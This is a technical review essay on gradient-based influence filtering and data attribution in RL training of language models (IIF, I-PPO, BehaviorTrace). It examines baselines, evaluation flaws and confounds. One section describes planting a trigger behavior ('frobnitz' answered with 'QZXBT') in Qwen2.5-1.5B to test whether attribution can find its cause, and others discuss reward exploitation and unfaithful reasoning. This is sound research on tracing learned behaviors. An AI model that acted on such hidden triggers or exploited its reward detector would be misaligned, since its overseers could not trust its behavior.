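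One such change is the length of the update. As in a single round, filtering can move the policy farther in the direction of the average push, much as a higher learning rate would. Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate for all five tasks trained with SGD, but chose $p$ separately for each task. If that rate was too low for some tasks, choosing $p$ may partly have substituted for tuning it. The use of SGD adds to this concern because PPO implementations mostly use Adam, and a baseline that learns slowly leaves more room for improvement. IIF also helped with Adam on BipedalWalker, which eases this concern.

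Random filtering doesn't rule out this explanation. Deleting records at random leaves the average push roughly unchanged but reduces the number of gradient steps, so the policy moves less in each round. If longer updates help in these tasks, IIF should do best, followed by standard PPO and then random filtering, which is the order Hu and colleagues found. Random filtering does rule out the explanation that ten passes over one buffer are too many and any reduction in training would help.

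Hu and colleagues cap the gradient length. When most minibatches exceed the cap, most steps have the same length, and filtering mainly changes their direction and number. The effect of step size therefore probably differs between tasks, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often the cap applied.

Filtering also reduces noise in the gradient. If many records disagree, successive minibatches push the policy in different directions. Deleting the minority records makes the minibatches more alike and the updates steadier. This can help even if the deleted records were accurate, because a policy may learn faster from a consistent, slightly biased signal than from a noisy, unbiased one.

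Consistency is harmful when the majority is due to luck. Suppose a move is neither good nor bad, and its ten records get advantages of +1 or −1 at random. If six are positive and four negative, the full buffer pushes the policy towards the move by 2 units. Deleting two of the negative records raises this to 4 units, and deleting all four raises it to 6, so filtering triples a push that came from chance. This harm grows with $p$, so it could also explain the instability that Hu and colleagues saw at $p = 100\%$.

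An experiment by Jia and colleagues fits an explanation based on steadier gradients. They ran IIF as a baseline for DTV, which deletes training units whose gradients oppose the current minibatch's average gradient. In their PPO version, a unit is a segment of a trajectory that ends when the episode or the buffer does. DTV has no return target and doesn't estimate how the policy's return will change. They used five seeds and two MiniGrid tasks, the empty room that Hu and colleagues used and a harder task in which the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal.

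In the empty room, the leave-one-out version of DTV learned substantially faster than IIF and standard PPO, but all the methods ended with similar returns. In the harder task, both versions of DTV did clearly better than IIF and standard PPO. This suggests that a filter can get its benefit from gradient agreement alone. However, the two methods are similar, because IIF's return score at the start of a round also measures agreement with an average gradient. DTV differs by scoring whole segments and recomputing the average at every gradient step. Jia and colleagues also had less reason to tune IIF carefully, because they were promoting their own method. Liu and colleagues, who proposed another rival filter, likewise found IIF weaker than their own in most tasks.

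Two experiments that Hu and colleagues do not report could separate the effect of accurate scoring from these side effects. One would tune standard PPO's learning rate separately for each task, as was done for IIF. The other would rescale each filtered update to the length of the unfiltered one, so that only the direction differs. If IIF kept most of its lead in both, it would be hard to attribute that lead to step size.

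## Evidence from whole training runs of language models

Two groups have also filtered rollouts over whole training runs of language models. Hu and colleagues used IIF to make a 2.7-billion-parameter model write less toxic text. Shu and colleagues trained five models on math, physics and everyday-reasoning questions, and scored each response against human-written solutions instead of the buffer it came from.

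### A target for whole responses

In PPO for language models, the reward model's score arrives at the last token, while the drift penalty applies at every token. The return target from the control tasks weights each token's log-probability by that token's own advantage, which mixes the score with the penalties. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a sequence-level target:

$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}_{-1}(x,y)\big]$$

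Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. $\hat A^{\text{ref}}_{-1}$ is the advantage at the last token, so whether the target favors or opposes the whole response depends on a single number.

The last token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Each earlier token's advantage is a scaled-down version of that error plus all the penalties in between.

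Suppose a response has 30 tokens and $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95. The reward model scores the response higher than the critic predicted, so the last error is +1. Each earlier token has an error of −0.1 from a penalty the critic didn't predict. The advantages are then positive for only the last eight tokens, and the first token's advantage is −1.32. The original target would oppose the first 22 tokens, while the sequence-level target favors all 30.

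With the original target, IIF improved faster than standard PPO at first, but soon plateaued and ended at the same level. With the sequence-level target, it clearly beat both. Hu and colleagues conclude that the new target suits a setting with whole responses and two sources of reward, but they don't test why the original target plateaus. The example suggests a possible reason: the penalties are small early in training and grow as the policy moves away from the reference copy, so they could distort the original target more in later rounds.

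The new target also changes what a negative score means. PPO's training loss still uses the token-by-token advantages, so the score no longer equals $g_i \cdot \bar g$, and training on a response can even change its likelihood in the opposite direction from the one the target favors. In the example, the 30 advantages sum to about −12.9. If the tokens' gradients have similar lengths and don't overlap much, training on this response makes it less likely overall, although the target increases when it becomes more likely. The response's own share of its score is therefore negative, and IIF would tend to delete it.

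Removing responses where the penalty dominates seems right if the goal is to raise the reward model's scores, but it may weaken the penalty, which is meant to keep the text natural. Hu and colleagues report reward and toxicity, but don't discuss whether the filtered model drifted farther from the reference copy or wrote less fluent text.

The target also depends on the critic being imperfect. The critic has read almost the entire response before its last prediction, so a very good critic would predict the score closely, and the last-token advantage would be near zero even for an excellent response.

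### Training GPT-Neo to write less toxic text

The model was GPT-Neo 2.7B, and most of the setup came from a Hugging Face guide. Each prompt was the first 10 to 15 tokens of a passage from a dataset of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The model wrote a 30-token continuation, and the reward was a toxicity detector's raw output for the label "neutral".

Each round collected 256 responses and made four passes over them, one response at a time. Training lasted 109 rounds and was repeated with three random seeds. IIF deleted the responses with negative scores, about half of each buffer. This matches the $p = 100\%$ setting that Hu and colleagues called suboptimal in the control tasks.

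| Seconds per round | IIF | Standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and scoring responses | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Forward pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Computing influence scores | 2.2 | – |
| Gradient steps | 40.4 | 85.6 |
| Total | 45.3 | 88.2 |

IIF matched standard PPO's reward in 32.8% of the training rounds and 16.8% of the runtime. The runtime percentage is the percentage of rounds multiplied by the ratio of IIF's time per round to standard PPO's. At these speeds, standard PPO takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes for 109 rounds, and IIF would match it in about 27 minutes. IIF converged to a higher reward in 48.5% of the rounds and 24.9% of the runtime.

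The time saved per round depends heavily on this setup. Gradient steps take up almost the whole round because PPO makes 1,024 of them, each on a single response, while generating 30 tokens takes almost no time. Larger minibatches would use the hardware better, and longer responses would take more time to generate. Filtering can't reduce generation time because it happens afterward.

Training on one response at a time may also have weakened the baseline. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, the guide in question, reports that larger minibatches made training smoother and gave better test results. As in the control tasks, some of IIF's gain may come from steadier updates, which larger minibatches would also provide without influence scores. The experiment needs a PPO baseline with larger minibatches to show how much of IIF's lead comes from choosing the right responses.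 Hu and colleagues also don't discuss a random-deletion run for this task.

### The test detector was built for Danish

A policy can learn to exploit the detector that rewards it, so Hu and colleagues tested their models with a different detector and different prompts. They took 400 toxic comments from the Wiki-Toxic dataset, used each full comment as a prompt, and measured the average toxicity of the continuations.

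The detector they name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, checks whether a Danish text is offensive, according to Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, the model card for this detector family. But the test prompts are in English.

In an example from the documentation for Hugging Face's toxicity measure, the Danish detector scores "she went to the library" at 0.0176 and an English insult at 0.0203. The default detector's maximum score on the same two sentences is 0.8564. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but the Danish detector barely separates them, so it may not measure toxicity in English at all.

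This mistake probably came from older code, since a script that younesbelkada (2023) published as *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* already combined the Danish detector with Wiki-Toxic. Because of it, the test curves provide little evidence that IIF made the model less toxic than PPO did.

The reward curves don't have this problem, because the training detector was built to separate neutral from toxic text. But both methods optimize the reward, and a raw detector output has no upper limit. Hugging Face's guide recommends the raw output because training converged more smoothly than with the alternatives, although the policy can keep earning more reward after its text is already harmless. The guide also warns that toxicity classifiers have known biases and that reducing toxicity can make a model's output less diverse.

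So the evidence supports the claim that IIF raises this reward in fewer rounds than this version of PPO. It is still unclear whether IIF also reduces toxicity more, though scoring the 400 continuations again with an English detector would be a quick check. The only later public run of IIF on this task seems to be by Liu and colleagues, four of whose six members also co-wrote the IIF paper.

### How Influence-Guided PPO works

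The method from Shu and colleagues, Influence-Guided PPO or I-PPO, takes its target from outside the buffer. A round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 64 questions, which fills a buffer of 512 episodes. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, minus the usual drift penalty, and a critic supplies the advantages.
2. The code computes the policy's average supervised loss on a validation set of human-written solutions, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{val}} \mid x_{\text{val}})$, and takes its gradient. This loss is low when the policy would be likely to write those solutions itself.
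3. For each episode, the code computes the gradient of the PPO loss. The episode's score is the dot product of this gradient with the validation gradient.
4. The code deletes the episodes with negative scores.
5. Each remaining episode gets a weight in the loss equal to its score divided by the average score of the remaining episodes.
6. PPO makes two passes over the weighted episodes.

If four episodes score 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the code deletes the last one and gives the others weights of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3.

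To see what the filter favors, suppose each response has one advantage $\hat A_i$, and ignore PPO's small entropy bonus. At the start of a round, the score of response $i$ is then $\hat A_i u_i$, where $u_i$ measures how much making that response more likely would also make the human solutions more likely.

I-PPO keeps a response if training on it moves the policy towards the human solutions. Training pulls the policy towards responses with a positive advantage and pushes it away from those with a negative advantage. A wrong answer that reads much like a human solution has a negative advantage and a positive $u_i$, so the filter deletes it.

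The advantage also appears in both the weight and the PPO loss, so a kept response pushes the policy in proportion to $\hat A_i^2 u_i$. If two responses are equally close to the human solutions and one has twice the advantage, it pushes four times as hard. The reweighting step therefore concentrates training on the most surprising successes.

Shu and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because the advantages in a GRPO group depend on one another. They treat PPO's advantages as constants when computing the scores.

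### What I-PPO gained

The five models were Rho-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-4B and LLaMA-3-8B, all of which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The datasets were GSM8K, CollegeMath and MATH for mathematics, OlympiadBench for physics, and ECQA for multiple-choice questions about everyday human behavior. The baselines were the fine-tuned starting model, GRPO and standard PPO.

The paper reports three measures. Exact match is the share of all sampled responses that are correct. Majority vote is the share of questions for which the most common answer is correct. Pass@K is the share of questions with at least one correct response. The table below gives selected results, with exact match in the first four columns and pass@K in the last two.

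| Model and dataset | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO | Pass@K, PPO | Pass@K, I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 39.7% | 40.3% | 46.1% | 72.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, OlympiadBench | 6.4% | 9.7% | 11.2% | 17.8% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.1% | 59.1% | 69.9% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-3-4B, ECQA | 68.9% | 70.1% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | 33.0% | 51.1% | 55.7% | 68.3% | 87.6% | 90.4% |

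Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset in the main comparison, I-PPO beat PPO by an average of 7.3 percentage points in exact match, 3.1 in majority vote and 1.8 in pass@K. So I-PPO mostly makes models more consistent on questions they could already sometimes answer, and enables them to answer few new ones. Shu and colleagues also interpret the small gains in pass@K as a sign that reinforcement learning steers a model towards abilities it already has.

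The paper reports statistically significant improvements in 36 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and measure. Applying its formula to the published means and standard errors also gives 36 significant improvements over PPO. These include all 15 exact-match gains, 13 of the majority-vote gains and 8 of the pass@K gains.

The count is less informative than it looks. The standard errors come from five independent runs "of the trained model", and the paper attributes some of the variation in exact match to floating-point differences. This wording suggests that the team trained one model per method and tested it five times. If so, the standard errors measure variation between evaluations, not between training runs. Results can vary a lot between training runs, as they did in Jia and colleagues' random-filtering runs. Gains in nearly every combination of model and dataset make luck an unlikely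 explanation for the overall pattern, but I wouldn't put much weight on any single row.

Scoring took about 0.12 seconds per episode, or roughly a minute for a full buffer, so I-PPO was slower per round than PPO early in training. Later rounds were faster because the filter kept fewer episodes, and the total training time was significantly shorter.

### Validating with the buffer or with outside data

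IIF and I-PPO both compute a gradient dot product, but their targets come from different data and fail in different ways.

| | IIF for toxicity | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | The round's own responses and advantages | Human-written solutions |
| Share of the buffer deleted | About half | Under half at first, over half later |
| Weight of the remaining responses | Equal | Proportional to the score |
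| Extra data needed | None | A set of worked solutions |

With the return target, a buffer used as its own validation data can't have a negative total score, so the filter never rejects the whole buffer and can only strengthen its overall update direction. The sequence-level target loosens this constraint because its gradient differs from the training gradient. But it relies on the same reward model and critic, so it can't correct their consistent errors.

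This constraint does not apply to an outside target, so the filter can delete an entire buffer whose gradients point in the wrong direction. The earlier buffer of four records had the gradients (2, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (0, 1). If the target's gradient is (−0.2, −1), the scores are −0.4, −1.2, −0.3 and −1, and the filter deletes all four.

I-PPO stops training when no episode in the buffer has a positive score. For Rho-1B on GSM8K, positive scores clearly outnumbered negative ones in the first 100 steps. Between steps 200 and 300, negative scores came to outnumber positive ones, and the scores clustered around zero. The run ended at about step 382.

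Shu and colleagues interpret this as convergence, meaning that the model has mastered the material and can learn little from new responses. That explains why the scores shrink, because a policy that gets the results its critic expects has small advantages. But these models still had plenty to learn, since Rho-1B got more than half of its GSM8K responses wrong after training and only 7.3% of its OlympiadBench responses right.

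Another possibility is that the policy learned to solve problems in ways that differ from the human solutions. Responses that would have improved its accuracy could then get negative scores because of how they are written. A simple test would be to continue with ordinary PPO from the point where I-PPO stops. If accuracy keeps rising, the filter ended training too early.

*GradAlign* falls between the two approaches. It needs held-out problems whose answers can be checked, but not worked solutions. It always trains on the top-ranked problems, so it never runs out of data but also can't reject a bad batch outright.

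### Human solutions as an extra training signal

I-PPO trains only on text that the policy wrote, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but its filter in effect adds some supervised learning to PPO. Every response it keeps has a positive score, which means that, to first order, training on that response raises the probability of the human solutions. The weights are also positive, so under plain gradient descent the combined update does the same.

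Standard PPO learns from its rewards only whether each answer is right, while I-PPO also gets information in every round about what a good solution looks like. I-PPO's lead over PPO therefore combines better selection of responses with more data about good reasoning. Shu and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is PPO with a small supervised loss on the same solutions added to its objective.

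Their ablations, mostly on Rho-1B, help with other questions:

- Deleting half of the episodes at random did worse than I-PPO, so a smaller buffer doesn't explain the gains.
- Giving all the remaining episodes equal weight also lowered performance, and the same happened with the four larger models.
- Using less of the validation set lowered performance somewhat, although the results largely stabilized at 75% of it.
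- Adding a process reward model, which grades each reasoning step, to standard PPO gave results comparable to I-PPO, but I-PPO did better overall. The process reward model failed on OlympiadBench and ECQA, which lie outside the mathematics it was trained on.

Of these competing methods, the process reward model came closest, and it is the only one that also uses extra information about the quality of the reasoning. This is consistent with the view that much of the benefit comes from the extra information, however training uses it.

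If a dataset has an official validation set, I-PPO uses all of it. Otherwise, Shu and colleagues randomly extract 10% of the training data for validation. "Extract" suggests that they removed these questions from the training prompts, but they don't say so explicitly. If the questions stayed in, the filter would sometimes compare a response with the worked solution to the same question. Either way, the test questions remain separate, so this isn't leakage in the usual sense.

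I-PPO needs worked solutions from each domain, which may be harder to get than a way of checking answers. This limits the claim that it extends to any domain without extra training. The paper acknowledges that errors in the validation set make the scores less accurate.

I found no independent replication or published critique of I-PPO as of October 2026. Neither group has tested whether a response's score predicts the effect of deleting that response alone and repeating the round. For language models, the evidence that these scores measure influence accurately is therefore indirect, and comes from the performance of models trained on the filtered responses.

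### Does the filter remove unfaithful reasoning?

Shu and colleagues also claim that I-PPO detects responses that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This would be valuable if true, because a reward based on the final answer can't detect them.

To test it, they read a random 10% of the correct responses to math questions and found three patterns. A "false positive" has flawed steps that happen to lead to the right answer. "Nonsensical reasoning" doesn't lead to the answer. A "reasoning shortcut" has correct steps and a correct answer but skips intermediate work. GPT-4o then labeled every correct response as one of these or as sound. For each incorrect response, GPT-4o followed the written steps to a final answer, and the response counted as unfaithful if that answer differed from the one it gave.

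The table shows how common the patterns were among correct responses to math questions.

| Model | Shortcuts, negative score | Shortcuts, positive score | Other two patterns, negative score | Other two patterns, positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 30.4% | 18.8% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.1% | 15.3% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7% | 13.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3-4B | 23.1% | 10.7% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
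| LLaMA-3-8B | 27.3% | 11.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

In all five models, the filter removes a larger share of the responses that GPT-4o marked down. GPT-4o's prompt contained only the question and the response, so the influence score couldn't have affected its labels.

It is less clear that these responses are unfaithful. Reasoning is usually called unfaithful when the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer, and GPT-4o can't determine that from the text. Shortcuts also make up between 74% and 94% of the flagged responses with negative scores, and many of them are just brief. In one published example, a pet store has 14 cats, and its ratio of cats to dogs is 2 to 3. The response says there are 3 dogs for every 2 cats, so there are 21 dogs, which is correct and easy to check.

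The other two patterns are closer to what most people would call bad reasoning, but they are rare in the larger models. A human reviewer checked 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 93. The paper prints four of the disagreements, and in three of them GPT-4o labeled a response a false positive when the human judged its reasoning correct. Three false alarms per hundred responses would account for most of the 2% in the last three rows, but they would not explain why the rate is about three times as high among responses with negative scores, unless false alarms are also more common there.

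They might cluster there if both the filter and GPT-4o favor responses that spell out their steps. Shu and colleagues provide some evidence that the filter does. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into a small number of recurring features, on Qwen2.5-3B's responses and had GPT-5 describe the features. The features most common among positively scored responses involve explicit step-by-step arithmetic, and one involves ending with a separate answer line in the required format. The features most common among negatively scored responses mostly involve arithmetic and logical errors, but one describes just a one- or two-step calculation with a concise answer.

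This is expected from a filter whose target is a set of worked solutions. It probably removes some bad reasoning and some good reasoning that is short. Comparing responses of similar length would help separate the two.

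## Evidence from a planted behavior with a known cause

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which rollouts taught the model a behavior, so attribution scores can't be checked against a known answer. One solution is to plant a behavior and check whether attribution identifies the rollouts that taught it. Nautiyal, an independent researcher, did this for GRPO in a preprint of October 2026 and released the evaluation code as BehaviorTrace. The preprint tests existing estimators and doesn't propose a new one.

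### Planting the behavior

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the string "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy already produces occasionally, and an ordinary model would almost never produce this one, so the experiment began with a 200-step supervised warm-up on ten examples of the behavior. GRPO training then ran for 1,000 steps, and during the first 200 a response with the planted answer earned a bonus reward. The rollouts that earned the bonus are the ground truth, so a good attribution method should rank them above the rest.

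This ground truth is useful only if the boosted rollouts caused the behavior. Nautiyal checked this by leaving them out of training. The behavior dropped by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three comparisons, and by 0 when random rollouts were left out instead.

The check used an earlier setup that closely resembled the scored runs, not the scored runs themselves. The drops differ by more than a factor of two, and the strength of the behavior varied widely between runs with identical settings. The model had already learned the answer during the warm-up, so the check shows that the boosted rollouts strengthened the behavior, not that they created it.

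Leaving out all the boosted rollouts at once also can't show how much any single one mattered, and GRPO's group-relative advantages make the labels even less accurate. If one response in a group of four earns the bonus and the rewards are otherwise equal, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so half of the total weight in the group's update is on responses without the planted answer. Making those responses less likely makes the planted answer more likely, yet they aren't labeled as causes. If all four responses earn the bonus, every advantage is zero and none of them contributes to the policy gradient, yet all four are labeled as boosted rollouts. Even a perfect influence estimate therefore wouldn't reproduce these labels exactly.

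### Three estimators and a control without a target

Nautiyal scored whole training steps with three existing estimators, each of which compares training gradients with the gradient of a target for the planted behavior. TracInCP is the checkpoint version of TracIn. GAS is the same sum with cosines in place of dot products:

$$\text{TracInCP}_i = \sum_{t \in \mathcal T} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_i^{(t)} \cdot g_f^{(t)}, \qquad \text{GAS}_i = \sum_{t \in \mathcal T} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; \frac{g_i^{(t)} \cdot g_f^{(t)}}{|g_i^{(t)}|\,|g_f^{(t)}|}$$

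Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of saved checkpoints, $g_i^{(t)}$ is the training gradient at checkpoint $t$, and $g_f^{(t)}$ is the target's gradient there.

GAS was developed because gradient length also caused problems for influence estimation in supervised learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Classifiers trained without the zeros were close to guessing on new zeros, while those trained with them always answered "airplane", so the zeros clearly caused this behavior. None of the standard influence estimators consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples.

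The networks learned the zeros quickly, so the loss on them became tiny. An example with a tiny loss has a tiny gradient and therefore a low score. Once Hammoudeh and Lowd scaled every gradient to length one, zeros consistently filled the top five. LESS, a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, also normalizes gradients. It ranks examples by cosine so that long answers don't dominate, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026).

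The third estimator is modeled on TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections and then discounts directions that many training gradients share.

Nautiyal's most important control ranks steps by the length of their gradients, $|g_i|$, and uses no target, so its ranking would be the same for "frobnitz", flattery or any other behavior. If a targeted estimator can't beat it, the experiment provides no evidence that the target contributes anything.

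All of these methods need gradients for the whole model, and storing one for each of the 1,000 steps would take about 3 terabytes at two bytes per number. BehaviorTrace shrinks the gradients with CountSketch. This technique assigns each parameter a random sign and one of $m$ buckets, and then adds up the signed gradient entries in each bucket. The dot product of two sketches is

$$S(x)\cdot S(y) = x \cdot y + \sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ \text{same bucket}}} s_i s_j\, x_i y_j$$

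The extra terms average to zero because the signs $s_i$ are random. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), which uses the same technique, also treats the estimate as unbiased with controlled error. For two gradients at nearly right angles, the typical error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ buckets, or 0.001 with a million.

Sketching the full gradient is safer than keeping the gradients of only a few layers, which could leave out the matrix the model uses both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Much of what the model learns about a single planted token may be in that token's row of this matrix. BehaviorTrace checks that the sketch covers the parameters and tokens involved in the behavior.

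### Every method finds the right period and stops there

The measure for steps is precision, the share of true causes among the items a method ranks highest. The table shows the chance level, which is the precision of a random ranking, for the period in which the planted behavior was trained and for the whole run.

| Seed | Chance inside the trained window | Chance over the whole run, if the window is 200 of 1,000 steps | Score of a random ranking over the whole run |
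|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.472 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.086 | 0.081 |

The third column divides the second by five and is not from the preprint, but the random rankings fit it well.

Over the whole run, the targeted estimators reached about 4 to 5 times chance. Ranking by gradient length reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and on two of the three seeds it matched or beat the best targeted estimator, so the targeted estimators' scores alone don't show successful attribution. When Nautiyal looked only inside the trained window, every method was at chance.

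Both results can be true because a method can score well above the whole run's chance level without knowing which items in the trained window are causes. A method that picks at random from the window has an expected precision of about 0.47, which is exactly five times the chance level for the whole run. The control's 4.2 to 4.5 times chance would result if 84–90% of its picks came from the window and were random within it. Picking only true causes would give about 11 times chance, and none of the methods came near that.

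Nautiyal gives lack of headroom as a reason steps were hard to rank within the window. A step's score applies to all its rollouts, so if nearly every step in the window mixes boosted and unboosted rollouts in similar proportions, even the best possible ranking of steps can't do much better than chance. Results inside the window are therefore weak evidence against the estimators.

The results over the whole run also don't show that GAS missed the planted behavior. GAS divides out the length of each gradient, so its high score must come from something other than length, and gradients inside the window may well point towards the planted behavior. But a control with no target scored just as well, so this step-level test can't distinguish a method that detects the behavior from one that detects only that the model was learning. Anyone who had run the test without the control would have reported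 a success.

### Why gradient size marks the trained steps

Groups with identical rewards add nothing to GRPO's policy gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how much the other groups contribute when rewards are either 0 or 1. If $k$ of a group's $G$ responses succeed, the group's gradient at the start of a round is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar v_{S} - \bar v_{F})$$

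where $\bar v_S$ and $\bar v_F$ are the average log-probability gradients of the successes and the failures. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of four it is 0.43 with one success, 0.5 with two, and 0 with none or four.

A step's gradient is the average over its groups. Suppose a step has eight groups, and each group with mixed rewards contributes a gradient of length 1. If only one group is mixed, the average has length 0.125. If six are mixed, the length is $\sqrt 6/8 \approx 0.31$ when their gradients point in unrelated directions and 0.75 when they all point the same way. Either way, a longer gradient mostly means that more groups had mixed rewards.

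Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. A group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a group with rewards 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 get almost the same advantages. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be a hundred times smaller than the first's. So under GRPO, the length of a step's gradient depends a lot on how many groups had varying rewards, and much less on how large the differences in reward were.

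The bonus makes rewards vary between responses that contain the planted answer and responses that don't. Steps with the bonus therefore tend to have long gradients, and Nautiyal describes the contrast as a cliff between trained and untrained steps. Finding the cliff from gradient length requires no information about what the model was learning in the steps with long gradients.

The effect is probably large in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick calculated how often groups would have identical rewards on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates. With eight responses per group, 44% of the groups would contribute nothing, and drawing groups from the logged responses gave nearly the same figure. This share changes as the policy improves and the problems become easier for it, and gradient length changes with it.

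Under plain gradient descent, a step with a longer gradient has more influence on the model as a whole, but gradient length doesn't measure influence on any particular behavior. If a run teaches the model arithmetic, formatting and flattery in different periods, ranking steps by gradient length gives the same list for all three, so a developer looking for the source of the flattery could end up reading arithmetic rollouts.

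For the methods in earlier sections, the danger depends on how they use the score. Gradient length has no sign, so it can't by itself explain how IIF separates records with positive scores from those with negative ones. But it can determine the order of records with the same sign, and Hu and colleagues delete the most negative records first and interpret the most positive ones. It would be useful to also compare IIF with a rule that deletes negative-score records in random order, or one that ranks records by gradient length alone. The mechanism may be weaker in PPO, since it comes from the way GRPO normalizes rewards within a group.

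### The local-buffer baseline

BehaviorTrace includes a baseline called "local-buffer" that scored 0.000 over the whole run. Despite its name, it does something different from the local attribution in Hu and colleagues' framework, so its score does not show that local attribution fails.

The local-buffer baseline selects a window of steps late in training. All the boosted rollouts came from the first 200 steps, so every item it selects is wrong, and its score would be 0.000 however well gradient products work. Inside the trained window, the baseline gives every item the same score. Nautiyal's precision measure assigns ties the chance level, so the baseline's scores on the three seeds (0.4716, 0.4678 and 0.4322) exactly equal chance.

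In this experiment, Hu and colleagues' one-round score would compare each rollout from round 50 with a target evaluated at that round's parameters, then do the same for round 51, and so on. A boosted rollout from round 50 could score high. BehaviorTrace doesn't include this calculation, so the 0.000 isn't evidence for or against the one-round score.

The baseline does illustrate a mistake a developer could make. Someone who notices a habit in a finished model and scores only the last buffer will miss every earlier cause, and in this experiment all the causes came earlier.

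### Ranking single responses

Steps are a coarse unit, so Nautiyal also tested whether GAS can pick out individual responses. The training logs stored hashes of the rollouts instead of their text, so the test used new responses generated by the step-100 checkpoint of each of the three runs. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen response with the planted behavior above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

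This comes closer to Hu and colleagues' method than the local-buffer baseline does, because it compares the gradients of individual responses with a target at a single checkpoint. But GAS ignores the length of the gradients, and the responses are not the ones that trained the model. The test also concerns whether a response contains QZXBT, which is different from whether it taught the model to write QZXBT, since a response without it can push the model towards the behavior by getting a negative advantage.

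By step 100, the behavior was 82 to 93% saturated, so the policy gave a low probability to responses without the planted answer. Nautiyal measured fluency as the average log-probability per token. At all three checkpoints, fluency separated responses with the planted answer from those without it at least as well as every gradient score from the same draw. An estimator that only tracked how typical a response was for the policy would therefore have scored well. The confound was weaker at the least saturated checkpoint, as expected if saturation caused it.

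To remove the effect of fluency, Nautiyal fitted a straight line from fluency to score within each group and subtracted the line's predictions from the scores. If a score were just a linear function of fluency, nothing would remain and its AUC would fall to 0.5.

After this correction, GAS and gradient length each beat chance on only two of the three seeds, and which one did better varied by seed. Both beat chance on seed 2, where the interval for gradient length was 0.684 to 0.789 and the lower end of the interval for GAS was 0.573. With fresh responses, GAS scored 0.446 at the seed 0 checkpoint and 0.526 at the seed 1 checkpoint. In one case, new responses from the same checkpoint were enough to reverse the result for that seed.

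Saturation makes such reversals more likely. If 90 of 100 responses contain the behavior, the AUC depends on where the other 10 rank. An uninformative score would then have a standard deviation of about 0.10 between draws, so 0.6 and 0.4 would both be within chance variation. With 200 responses, 20 of them without the behavior, the standard deviation would still be about 0.07. Nautiyal's confidence intervals come from resampling the responses in one draw, so they don't cover variation between draws or between training runs. Two draws per checkpoint are too few to separate these sources of variation, as the preprint acknowledges.

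The fluency correction may remove some real signal along with the confound, because training on boosted rollouts makes the planted answer more probable and therefore makes responses containing it more fluent. The correction is also linear, so a curved relationship between fluency and score could survive it. Nautiyal also compared responses matched for fluency, but only seed 2 had enough of them for a useful test. It remains unclear whether GAS contains a weak signal about individual responses, and the results show that a single run can't settle the question.

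Sindlinger and colleagues use a design that might avoid part of this problem. They compute each training example's influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and rank examples by the difference. Anything that affects both sentences equally cancels out. For the planted behavior, one could compute the influence on QZXBT and subtract the influence on another nonsense string in the same position. Influence from general fluency should then mostly cancel without having to be estimated.

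The most consistent result was for individual tokens. On all three seeds, the gradient of the planted token aligned with a target built from a response that contained the behavior. Nautiyal treats this as a lead rather than a working method because it comes from one token whose input and output weights are shared.

### The checklist and the limits of the study

Nautiyal turns these problems into a checklist for anyone who evaluates attribution in reinforcement learning, and BehaviorTrace implements each item:

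- Compare every targeted estimator with a ranking by gradient length alone.
- Before fixing a threshold for success, work out the chance level and the best score the test allows, and check that the threshold lies between them with room to spare.
- Use gradients of the whole model, and verify that they cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behavior.
- Build the target from responses in which the behavior actually occurs. A continuation written for the purpose gave alignments near zero or below, and on seed 2 it pointed the wrong way.
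- Include a fluency baseline, and control for fluency when reading the results.
- Use several seeds and several draws of responses.

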